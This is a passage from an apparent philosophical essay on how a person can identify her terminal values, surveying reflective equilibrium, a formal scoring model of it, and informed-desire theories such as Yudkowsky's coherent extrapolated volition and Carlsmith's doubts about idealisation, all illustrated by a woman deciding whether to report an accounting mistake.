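The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked what justifies the rules people use to draw conclusions, such as predictions about the future based on the past. He answered that the rules and the particular inferences people accept justify each other when they agree. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail, 2011) explains that Goodman thought philosophers had drawn too sharp a line between justifying such reasoning and describing how people actually do it.

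John Rawls had already begun something similar in ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for principles that would account for people's considered moral judgments, and compared the task to the study of inductive logic. He introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wanted to justify principles for a just society. He started from convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Someone surer of these convictions than of a principle has good reason to reject the principle if the two conflict. But Rawls treated even these convictions as provisional fixed points, which a person may later revise.

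Mikhail points out that Rawls also used reflective equilibrium to describe people's sense of justice. Rawls thought that the best description fits the judgments a person makes after considering several conceptions of justice, rather than before. This descriptive use is closer to what someone wants when she tries to identify her terminal values, because she is also trying to describe something about herself.

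In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels criticised the common view that a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that account for them. He argued that, on this view, it is almost impossible to justify a theory without giving the judgments a privileged status. He therefore added a third set of beliefs, the background theories that support one principle over another, such as theories of what a person is or what morality does for a society. Philosophers have since used the method in logic and the theory of rationality, and Brophy (2025) applies it to large language models.

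### The procedure

A person first chooses which judgments to start from. Rawls wanted considered judgments, which people make calmly, with adequate information and with no stake in the result. The woman's remark to her colleague about trust would hardly qualify, since she made it on the spot to someone who thought her foolish. Considered judgments can be about single cases or can be quite general.

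Rawls also discarded judgments that people make with hesitation. Knight objects to this in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Suppose two principles, P and Q, give different answers in ten cases, and someone hesitantly agrees with P in nine of them but is completely sure of Q's answer in the tenth. If she discards her hesitant judgments, she will choose Q, even though P fits what she thinks in nine cases. Knight would let her keep every judgment and weigh it by her confidence. This seems the better advice for finding values, because a person may hesitate where two things she cares about conflict.

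Next she proposes a principle that covers several cases and compares its implications with her judgments. When they conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible and compares again. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes this back and forth as characteristic of the method. If she considers only principles that already fit her judgments fairly well, and changes just a few details, she reaches a narrow equilibrium.

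To reach a wide equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could, so he compared his own theory with only a few familiar ones. Knight adds that she should find out what other people think and seek out experiences that might correct a one-sided upbringing. For instance, a middle-class white man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women.

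Philosophers usually prefer wide equilibrium because they want the most defensible view. But Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically in the process, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what she already values. If the woman reads Kant and comes away caring about honesty for its own sake, she may have discovered a value she already had or acquired a new one. Mikhail notes that Rawls regarded both narrow and wide equilibrium as part of the study of human psychology, while Daniels separated the wide kind from psychology. It would help her to reach a narrow equilibrium first and then keep track of what changes it. If she drops a judgment because it rested on a factual mistake, she has probably learned something about the values she had, but if she adopts a new ideal because of an argument, her values may have changed.

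Background theories also create a risk of circularity. Suppose the woman argues that people have a deep interest in knowing the truth about their own affairs, even when it makes no difference to them. This theory supports her honesty. But if she believes it only because she feels she ought to report the undiscoverable mistake, she is counting the same reaction twice. Daniels's independence constraint requires a background theory to rest on judgments at least partly different from those behind the principle it supports. She would satisfy it if she had reached the theory by thinking about patients who want to know their diagnosis even though no treatment exists.

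The philosopher D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy the constraint artificially by holding back some of their judgments and bringing them in later as background. Knight replies that the constraint doesn't allow this. If a judgment supports the principle, the person can't also use it to support the background theory, no matter when she mentions it.

### The honest woman reaches equilibrium

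Suppose the woman thinks about her honesty some months later, when she has stopped minding about the bonus. She writes down four judgments:

- Accounts: I had good reason to report the mistake.
- Shredder: I would have had good reason to report it even if nobody could have found out and the client was going to shred the accounts unread.
- Deathbed: If I told a comforting lie to a dying man who had asked to hear only good news, there would be something to regret, even if lying was the right thing to do.
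- Party: If I told a friend a fib to keep her surprise party secret, there would be nothing to regret.

She begins with the principle she gave her colleague, that honesty matters to her only for the sake of trust. It fits Accounts, and it fits Party too, because the friend will laugh when she finds out. But no trust is at stake in Shredder or Deathbed, so the principle implies she has no reason to report the mistake in Shredder and nothing to regret in Deathbed. She rechecks both cases to see whether she was imagining some risk of discovery, and she remains sure of her judgments. She had never examined the principle before her colleague asked, so she gives it up.

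She tries another principle, that it matters to her for its own sake not to tell people things she knows to be false, or leave such things uncorrected. She limits it to what she tells people because bluffing at poker doesn't bother her, and a bet is not a statement. The new principle fits Accounts, Shredder and Deathbed, but it conflicts with Party. This time she doubts the judgment. She would rather change the subject if that kept the secret just as well, so she does mind the fib a little. She had overlooked this because the party was so obviously worth it. She revises her judgment of Party to say that the fib is worth telling but leaves something to regret. Her principle now agrees with all four judgments, and she has reached a narrow equilibrium.

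To widen it, she considers the rival principle that honesty matters to her only as a way of respecting people. This fits Accounts and Shredder. But the dying man asked to be lied to, and the friend would be glad of the lie, so neither lie is disrespectful, and the principle can't explain why she regrets them.

She also considers whether lying makes her uneasy only out of habit, because her parents punished lies. But they also taught her to finish everything on her plate, and her unease about leaving food faded once she saw no point in finishing it. Her reluctance to lie has not faded, and she would be sorry to lose it. Her belief that mere habits fade comes from her experience with food, so it doesn't depend on any of the four judgments. This is weak evidence for her principle, since some habits last longer than others. She reaches an equilibrium in which honesty is a terminal value, though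 she may also value it for the sake of trust. Someone else could start from the same four judgments and reach a different equilibrium, for example by dismissing Deathbed as sentimentality.

### A formal model

The woman had to decide for herself what was "less credible". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) replaces such decisions with rules a computer can follow. Its model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the list, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

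The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores, with a maximum of 1 each. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each implication of the theory on which the person has no view costs 0.3. If *D* is the total penalty and *N* is the number of sentences on the list, leaving out their negations,

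account = 1 − (*D*/*N*)²

Faithfulness compares a person's current commitments with her initial ones, using the same formula. Each initial commitment that she has dropped or now denies costs 1 point, while new commitments cost nothing. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications. For a theory with *n* principles and *m* sentences in its content,

systematicity = 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*m*)²

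The overall score is a weighted average. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The person picks the theory with the highest overall score given her commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. She is in equilibrium if her commitments are consistent with her theory and no other combination of commitments and theory would score higher. The equilibrium is full if the theory also implies all her commitments and nothing else.

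The woman's case, which is not one of theirs, needs a list of six sentences: her four judgments, the trust principle and the honesty principle. At first she accepts the four judgments as she wrote them down and has no view on the principles. The trust principle contradicts Shredder and Deathbed, which costs 2 points. It also implies itself and the falsity of the honesty principle, and these cost 0.3 each because she hasn't accepted them. The honesty principle contradicts only Party, so its penalty is 1 point lower:

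Trust: account = 1 − (2.6/6)² ≈ 0.81

Honesty: account = 1 − (1.6/6)² ≈ 0.93

Each theory has a single principle, and she hasn't changed any judgments yet, so both theories get 1 on the other two scores. Overall, trust scores about 0.934 and honesty about 0.975, so she adopts the honesty principle.

She then adjusts her commitments. If she accepts everything else the principle implies but keeps Party, account is 0.972 and faithfulness is 1, for an overall score of 0.990. If she reverses Party as well, account is 1 and faithfulness is 0.972, for an overall score of 0.997. She therefore reverses it and reaches a full equilibrium, but only because account has more weight than faithfulness. If the two weights were swapped, she would keep Party and stop there, which wouldn't count as an equilibrium because that judgment would still contradict her principle.

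The model is limited as a way to find terminal values because it records which sentences imply which, but not what a person values for the sake of something else. If the list contained only Accounts and Shredder, the honesty principle and the respect principle would score the same, although honesty is terminal under one and derived under the other. Someone looking for terminal values needs cases like Deathbed to separate the two principles, and has to find those cases by thought experiment.

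Systematicity also favours theories with few principles, which may be a virtue in a theory but is no evidence that a person has few terminal values. A second principle may lower systematicity only slightly, from 1 to 0.97 when there are six sentences in the content. Still, a preference for fewer principles could encourage the mistake Greenberg thinks he made when he reduced most of his values to happiness and suffering. The model also covers only narrow equilibrium, although Beisbart and colleagues suggest that background theories could be added as fixed assumptions.

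### Axioms or the centre of a web?

Rawls said that he never appealed to self-evidence, either for general principles or for particular convictions. If every principle and conviction is open to revision, it isn't obvious that the method can identify terminal values at all. It might reveal only which values are central, meaning that many of the person's other beliefs depend on them.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies beliefs in reflective equilibrium. On the coherentist reading, the most common one, a belief is justified by how it fits into a system of beliefs that support one another. Shredder and the honesty principle, for example, support each other. Daniels wrote in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry that defenders of the method therefore don't need to find special credentials for any of their starting beliefs.

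On the modest foundationalist reading, some judgments have a little credibility of their own. Knight supports this with a thought experiment about two packages of judgments, principles and background theories that are each perfectly coherent but contradict each other. Someone who reflects on both and accepts one can't give its coherence as her reason, since the other is just as coherent. The package she accepts is favoured by the fact that she actually believes it. Knight concludes that reflective equilibrium combines both kinds of justification. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, likewise hold that coherence can increase credibility but can't create it from nothing. In their view, some judgments must have independent credibility, though never enough to justify them without the support of others.

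Honesty is not an axiom on either reading, because the coherentist reading has no starting points for justification, and on the modest foundationalist reading the woman's starting points are judgments such as Shredder. She reaches the honesty principle only at the end.

But a value can be terminal without being an axiom, because a person's reasons for *believing* that she values honesty for itself are different from her reasons for *valuing* it. The woman has several reasons for the belief, including Shredder, Deathbed and the failure of the rival principles, but she isn't honest for the sake of any of them. Similarly, a geologist may need many observations to show which layer of rock lies at the bottom of a cliff, but the layer's position doesn't depend on her observations.

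The woman has to be careful about which kind of support she is relying on. If she accepts the honesty principle because she thinks people have an interest in knowing the truth about their own affairs, she may value honesty for the sake of that interest, which would make it a derived value. She also shouldn't assume that her most central values are terminal. Money is central to most people's plans, but they usually want it for what it buys. A terminal value need not be central, since a man may love birdsong for its own sake even if nothing else in his life depends on it.

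### Can coherence make a bad judgment credible?

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs coherent achieves little unless some of them were credible to begin with. He thought that holding a moral conviction firmly does not make it more credible than fiction. In a passage that Knight quotes, he asks, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Kelly and McGrath (2010) object that Rawls's conditions don't exclude terrible judgments, because a calm, well-informed person with nothing to gain could still be sure that morality requires killing people at random.

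Defenders answer that a person may have to give up some of the judgments she starts with. Beisbart and Brun give the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds on a fair roulette wheel makes black more likely. Someone could find a principle that fits this belief. But if she also has good reason to accept probability theory, a wide equilibrium will require her to give the belief up. They add that only some of the judgments that survive this process need independent credibility. They assume that people can tell to some degree which of their judgments deserve belief, and they argue that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume this too.

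These replies don't completely answer Kelly and McGrath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might still hold it in equilibrium. It compares him to a scientist so committed to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but it means that following the method doesn't guarantee a reasonable result.

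The objection is weaker when the question is what a person values. Brandt doubts that moral convictions are evidence of what is right, but they may still be good evidence of what the person who holds them values. If a man calmly and consistently judges that he should kill at random, the method may describe his values correctly, even though they are horrifying.

The same distinction applies to an objection from Peter Singer, who argued in 1974 that our moral intuitions probably come from discarded religions, warped views about sex and customs that groups once needed to survive. Such origins are a reason to distrust the intuitions as guides to right and wrong, but they don't show that a person no longer cares about the things in question, since a value can outlast whatever gave rise to it. It matters more whether the intuition depends on a belief the person has given up. If a man loses his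 faith and soon stops minding whether he works on Sundays, he probably valued the day of rest only because of his religion.

Coherence can still mislead someone about her own values. Suppose the woman likes to think of herself as a person of principle, and this influences what she says about both Shredder and Deathbed. The two judgments would agree, but their agreement would be weak evidence of what she values, because the same self-image influenced both. Adding more cases wouldn't help if her self-image influenced those too. Daniels's constraint doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the judgments behind background theories. She would need evidence unaffected by her self-image, such as what she did when she was too hurried to think about how she would look. Brandt preferred a method that exposes a person's desires to the relevant facts.

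### Is the method empty?

Defenders of wide equilibrium can accept almost any criticism and still keep the method. If Singer shows that evolved emotions distort our judgments about some cases, they can add his evidence to their background theories and revise the judgments. Singer complained in 2005 that this makes the method "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz had argued in 1982 that the method merely sends us back to the usual arguments about the merits of various theories, and so is not a method in moral philosophy at all.

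T. M. Scanlon replied in 2003 that the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the method rules out two views. One is that we can pick out some class of judgments or principles as justified before we begin. The other is that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. So the woman has to consider her principles and her judgments about imaginary cases together. She can't treat a principle as beyond question because it seems self-evident, or ignore every judgment about an imaginary case because such cases are unrealistic.

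Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but not how to resolve a conflict. When the honesty principle contradicted Party, the woman still had to decide which to revise. Knight thinks critics expect too much, since no method can choose between moral views without relying on somebody's judgment. Beisbart and Brun make a related point by comparing reflective equilibrium with reliabilism, the theory that beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes. Reliabilists don't have to list every reliable process, and likewise a general account of justification doesn't have to say which intuitions to trust.

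The formal model resolves conflicts only after somebody has chosen the weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix them, whether they should depend on the topic, or whether each person should set her own. They admit that the last option may make the method seem arbitrary. For the woman, the weights determine whether she changes her mind about Party, but they don't affect which of her two principles she prefers, as long as account has some weight. Each theory has a single principle, but honesty contradicts one of her initial judgments and trust contradicts two, so honesty scores higher.

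## Finding values by asking what a better-informed self would want

A person can make her judgments and principles fully consistent and still be wrong about the facts behind them. The woman who reported her mistake has never seen how a client reacts to discovering a concealed error, and she can only guess how she would feel ten years after concealing one. Several philosophers have proposed asking what a person would want if she knew such things. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) trace the idea back at least to Sidgwick, who considered the view that a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he could accurately foresee the consequences of every action open to him.

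Most of these philosophers want to explain what is good for a person, not what she values for its own sake. But their procedures may also help identify her terminal values, because they are meant to remove desires that come only from ignorance or confusion.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they bear on what she wants. Nobody tries to sway her with praise, threats or moral language. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati notes that Brandt requires only available information. She thinks obvious objections to this limit lead naturally to requiring full information.

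The repetition matters because Brandt thinks people learn many desires and aversions by association, often in childhood. Suppose the woman's parents punished every lie, and lying has made her uneasy ever since. To test the unease, she would vividly and repeatedly remind herself that nobody is going to punish her now. Brandt would call the unease irrational if it faded.

Adrian Piper objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that cognitive psychotherapy is conditioning, not reasoning, so it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational from irrational ones. The therapy can also mislead someone looking for her terminal values. The woman may mind lying for its own sake because her parents punished her for it. If the therapy cured her of minding, it would have removed a terminal value, not shown that she never had one.

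A better-informed person also has different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film. He would benefit from looking up the session times, but a fully informed version of him already knows them and has no desire to look. Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser to the actual one. On his account, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means.

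Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist choosing between milk and water. As *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains, milk would make Lonnie feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes. A fully informed Lonnie would therefore want the actual Lonnie to want water. According to Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton holds that facts about the real Lonnie's dispositions determine what the informed Lonnie would want for him, so Lonnie's good does not depend on an imaginary person.

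David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and he understood valuing something as desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't would not value smoking in this sense. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis's ideal person needs completely accurate powers of imagination but doesn't need to know every truth. Sobel suggests this is presumably because many truths make no difference to one's sense of what it would be like to live an option.

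### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known recent version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which he tried to specify what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

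This Fred is so close to the actual one that we would simply say he wants box B. Other questions require us to imagine a Fred who differs much more from the actual one. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible futures would lead him to different answers. But he already has wishes that apply to the question, since he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

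Yudkowsky summarises his proposal as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The diamond example illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, which he takes to include thinking better, he imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

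What a person wants can change as they become more like the person they wish to be, even if the facts stay the same. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Fred actually hates Steve and has made up this justification. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

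People also develop through contact with one another, so "grown up farther together" rules out predicting what someone would become alone. The remaining clauses cover how the procedure should handle its own results. Where a person's future depends on decisions he hasn't made yet, the procedure should leave his options open. It should include only the desires he would want included, so Fred could ask it to ignore his hatred. It may also rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

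Yudkowsky later reduced the individual part of this to three changes, which Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists as more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. In one of its examples, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he saw a record of his emotions, he would find much bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change his mind.

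### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be uncertain or hard to trust, though he calls the measures makeshift. One is spread, or unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing anyone could learn today would settle whether you will, your volition about the banana has spread. Another is muddle, or self-contradiction. Someone who would reject the banana if given it and complain if not has a muddled volition, because neither outcome would satisfy them. The woman's volition would be muddled if she would despise herself for concealing the mistake but bitterly resent losing the bonus for reporting it.

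Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only a short distance, because people predict badly and enjoy interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept that. Yudkowsky would trust a distant self's warnings more than its positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a reason to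 fill our lives with cheesecake.

Yudkowsky combines many people's volitions by looking for strong agreement, not just by counting votes. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where people's volitions conflict, as they might over pizza toppings, the AI should leave the matter alone.

### What happens if the values and beliefs are separated wrongly

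Yudkowsky described the basic procedure in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, using the distinction between terminal values and beliefs. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An accurate model of his mind predicts that he will drink it. But if the model keeps his terminal values separate from his beliefs about the world, we can replace his beliefs with true ones and run the decision again. This time he chooses water. In the penicillin model, too, new beliefs about the drug changed the decision without changing the utility function.

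The procedure gives the right answer only if we correctly separate terminal values from derived ones. Suppose the woman with the accounts values honesty only for its own sake, and it is worth 4 to her, while the bonus is worth 3. A friend trying to work out what she would want if she were better informed has heard her say that people must be able to trust one another. He therefore assumes that honesty is worth 4 to her only as a means to trust. Both descriptions predict that she reports the mistake.

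The friend then learns that nobody would ever have found the mistake, so concealing it would have put trust at no greater risk. He corrects the belief and works out her decision again. In his model, honesty is now worth nothing to her, so she conceals the mistake, but by her actual values honesty is still worth 4, so she reports it.

The adviser would tell her that if she had known the facts, she would have wanted to keep quiet and take the bonus. His facts and arithmetic are correct, but he has discarded honesty, the only thing she cared about. The opposite error would be as bad. If a woman cared only about trust and he recorded her honesty as terminal, he would advise her to give up the bonus for something that meant nothing to her. In both cases, his advice would draw on more information but would be worse than leaving the woman's original decision alone, or at least no better.

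Some of what is in her mind may not fit either category. If she thinks that deceiving a client disrespects him, it may be unclear whether that is a belief someone could correct or part of what she values. The friend might try to find out whether the client would feel disrespected, but she may think that deception is disrespectful however the client feels. Even Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be messy, and he says that extracting a coherent set of values from it is not trivial.

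The friend can at least describe the result to her and see whether she accepts it. If she says she would still have reported the mistake, he has good reason to doubt his model. He could also do without a model by giving her the facts and letting her work out what follows from them. But new information can also change what a person values for its own sake, so if she changed her mind, he couldn't tell from that alone whether he had corrected a means or changed an end.

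### Could anyone be informed enough?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such theories are unworkable. One of his objections, as Muehlhauser and Williamson describe it, is that each person has too many informed selves. People's outlooks change, so a fully informed version of the woman at 30 might give different advice from a fully informed version of her at 60. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary, and combining their advice would require a way to weigh one self's preferences against another's.

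Sobel also doubts that one self could gain all the experience it needs. He thinks that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. In one of his examples, someone who has had many first kisses cannot experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Sobel therefore considers a self who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before living the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

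Sobel sees two problems with this. With the memories of many lives, she may see things too differently from how she saw them in any one life to judge those lives properly. The process might also drive her insane. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but a version of her who could endure so much might be too unlike the actual woman to speak for her. Sobel's remaining objection is that a perfected self might see her ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

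Rosati raises a different problem about authority. She thinks that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that full information can break the connection. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her informed self must be able to empathise with them. But if the actual person has no empathy, she may have no reason to care what her empathetic self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it.

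She also doubts that a fully informed self is a coherent idea. A person can compare licorice and peach ice cream without changing their tastes, but appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires sensibilities that a life of determined insensitivity would stifle. A self that could fully appreciate both lives would have to change personality so easily that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference between them.

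Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a self is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't affect theories that require the self to know everything a person is *capable* of knowing, or something similar, instead of everything there is to know. In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern makes a related point about Sobel, whose argument seems to require that the informed self never make a mistake. If a few mistakes are acceptable, as they are when people make everyday judgments about their own lives, the self needs less information.

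These replies are more convincing when the aim is to find someone's terminal values than when it is to define her good. To learn whether she would report a mistake that nobody could discover, the woman needs a few relevant facts and a clear picture of the choice. She can get both without experiencing and ranking every life she could live. But Rosati's point about authority still matters, because if her informed self needs new capacities to understand her options, it may also have new values. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what the informed self could reasonably want her to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to her.

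### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson try to answer Sobel by replacing the single informed self with many. They borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed an imaginary parliament for people unsure which moral theory is right. Their model would simulate many versions of the woman, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes.

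The parliament gives Sobel's many voices a way to reach a decision, and no member has to live several lives or lose her memory. It doesn't clearly solve the problem that improved selves may despise ordinary lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that no member could compare her life with all the others, that a parliament chosen at random might contain many who had gone mad, and that realistic simulations might be owed moral consideration. They think some imperfection is tolerable because they are proposing a way to *learn* what someone values, while Sobel was criticising theories of what a person's good *is*.

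The difficulty of weighing one self against another hasn't gone away, since somebody must choose the voting rules. A reader of the post asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final solution to conflicts between persons. Its starting point for bargaining also turned out to matter. In Bostrom's original version, each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Arbital carries a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of the members want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If nothing at all counts as 0, the others can expect

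(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

The other members would do better to give the malicious members everything in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. A parliament of one person's possible selves could have the same problem if a few of those selves had become cruel enough.

The votes also don't show why the selves voted as they did. If 90 out of 100 informed selves would report the mistake, some may care about trust and others about honesty. To tell these apart, one would also have to ask them about a mistake nobody could discover, as the woman did in her thought experiment.

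Yudkowsky supports the parliament and sees no harm in having many voices, because it can include as many as the available computing power can model. He answers the better-off-dead objection by noting that people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation, and that a loss typically hurts about two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Such judgments can lead to circular preferences, so he thinks any extrapolation would have to turn them into judgments about outcomes themselves. The informed self would then no longer see the woman's ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own.

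Yudkowsky's answer to the claim that one must live a life to judge it is less complete. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would prefer to ask how his *current* values judge the addict's experiences. This is sensible, though he admits that it moves the difficulty to another part of the problem. The woman would have to know what her current values are before she could use them this way.

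### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch challenged this whole approach in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He compares it to checking the time on a watch. We make sure the battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve those desires first. The natural reason would be that better desires track something independent of them, but philosophers who take this approach deny that.

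Sobel criticises full information but defends idealisation against Enoch. Someone who wants to know which flavour of ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between samples and vary the order in which she tries them. These steps help her find out what each flavour is really like without assuming that one is the correct favourite. In the same way, information helps a person see what an option would be like as part of her life. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel would say that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not as it would be.

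This is a good answer to Enoch, but someone trying to identify terminal values may not need it. His challenge applies to theories on which the improved desires *create* the answer. If there is already a fact about whether the woman values honesty for itself, asking what she would want with better information is a way of tracking that fact, and Enoch's watch example shows why better conditions help.

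Donald Hubin proposed in 1996 to do without hypothetical desires and rely on the intrinsic desires people actually have. On his view, a person's informed reactions are evidence about desires she already had, so her disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted is a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically. Enoch asks why only intrinsic desires should count. That question matters for a theory of a person's good, but hardly for someone who wants to know which of her desires are intrinsic. Hubin's approach does require her to have definite intrinsic desires before she learns anything new.

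### Carlsmith's doubts

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot with a slot in its machinery that holds the instruction to maximise paperclips. It would be easy to make the robot cleverer without changing its values by leaving the slot alone. But one could also learn its values by reading the slot, so there would be no need to ask what a cleverer robot would want. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. He thinks idealisation seems more straightforward than it is because people confuse it with correcting mistakes about how to achieve their goals.

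Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. Alfred's mistake is like Fred's about the boxes, but most of Carlsmith's other cases don't involve that kind of mistake. Harriet, for example, wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. An idealised Harriet is supposed to lose the cruel desire, but her wish to be rid of it is also a desire, and no fact about the world shows that it should take priority.

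When an idealisation changes what someone wants for its own sake, it can be unclear whether she has learned something or lost something. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would regard it as a revelation. The woman would face the same problem if she learned that reading the complete history of accountancy would leave her indifferent to honesty.

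Carlsmith finds that letting a person's own attitudes decide which changes count as improvements leads to a circle. Her present attitudes may conflict or be mistaken, and if she consults her idealised attitudes instead, she needs to know how to idealise them. He compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by holding a vote under the best voting procedure. The idealised self's approval of the process that produced it is not enough to justify that process, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

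Carlsmith also worries that there may be no single answer. The order in which someone reads books or meets people might affect where her reflection ends, even if she eventually has every relevant experience. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and he allows that different procedures might converge. Even if they don't, hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, the woman could learn a good deal if nearly all her informed selves refused to deceive a client, even if they disagreed about white lies.

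His last worry is that people who look to an idealised self for their values become too passive, treating its verdict as something to discover and obey. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. On this view, if the woman hasn't settled whether honesty matters to her for its own sake, an idealised version of her can't settle it for her.

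A commenter on Carlsmith's essay agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defended it as a rule of thumb, as long as people idealise themselves in small steps and the self they reach at each step approves the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. The woman might begin by finding out how the client would have felt, and then decide whether she trusts herself, now that she knows this, to choose what to learn next. She could stop once she no longer recognised herself in the person giving the answers.

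## Reading values from choices

Introspection, reflective equilibrium and extrapolation all depend on what a person says, or on what somebody thinks she would say. An economist would probably start with what the woman did, and infer that she preferred reporting the mistake and going without the bonus to keeping quiet and having it. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference.

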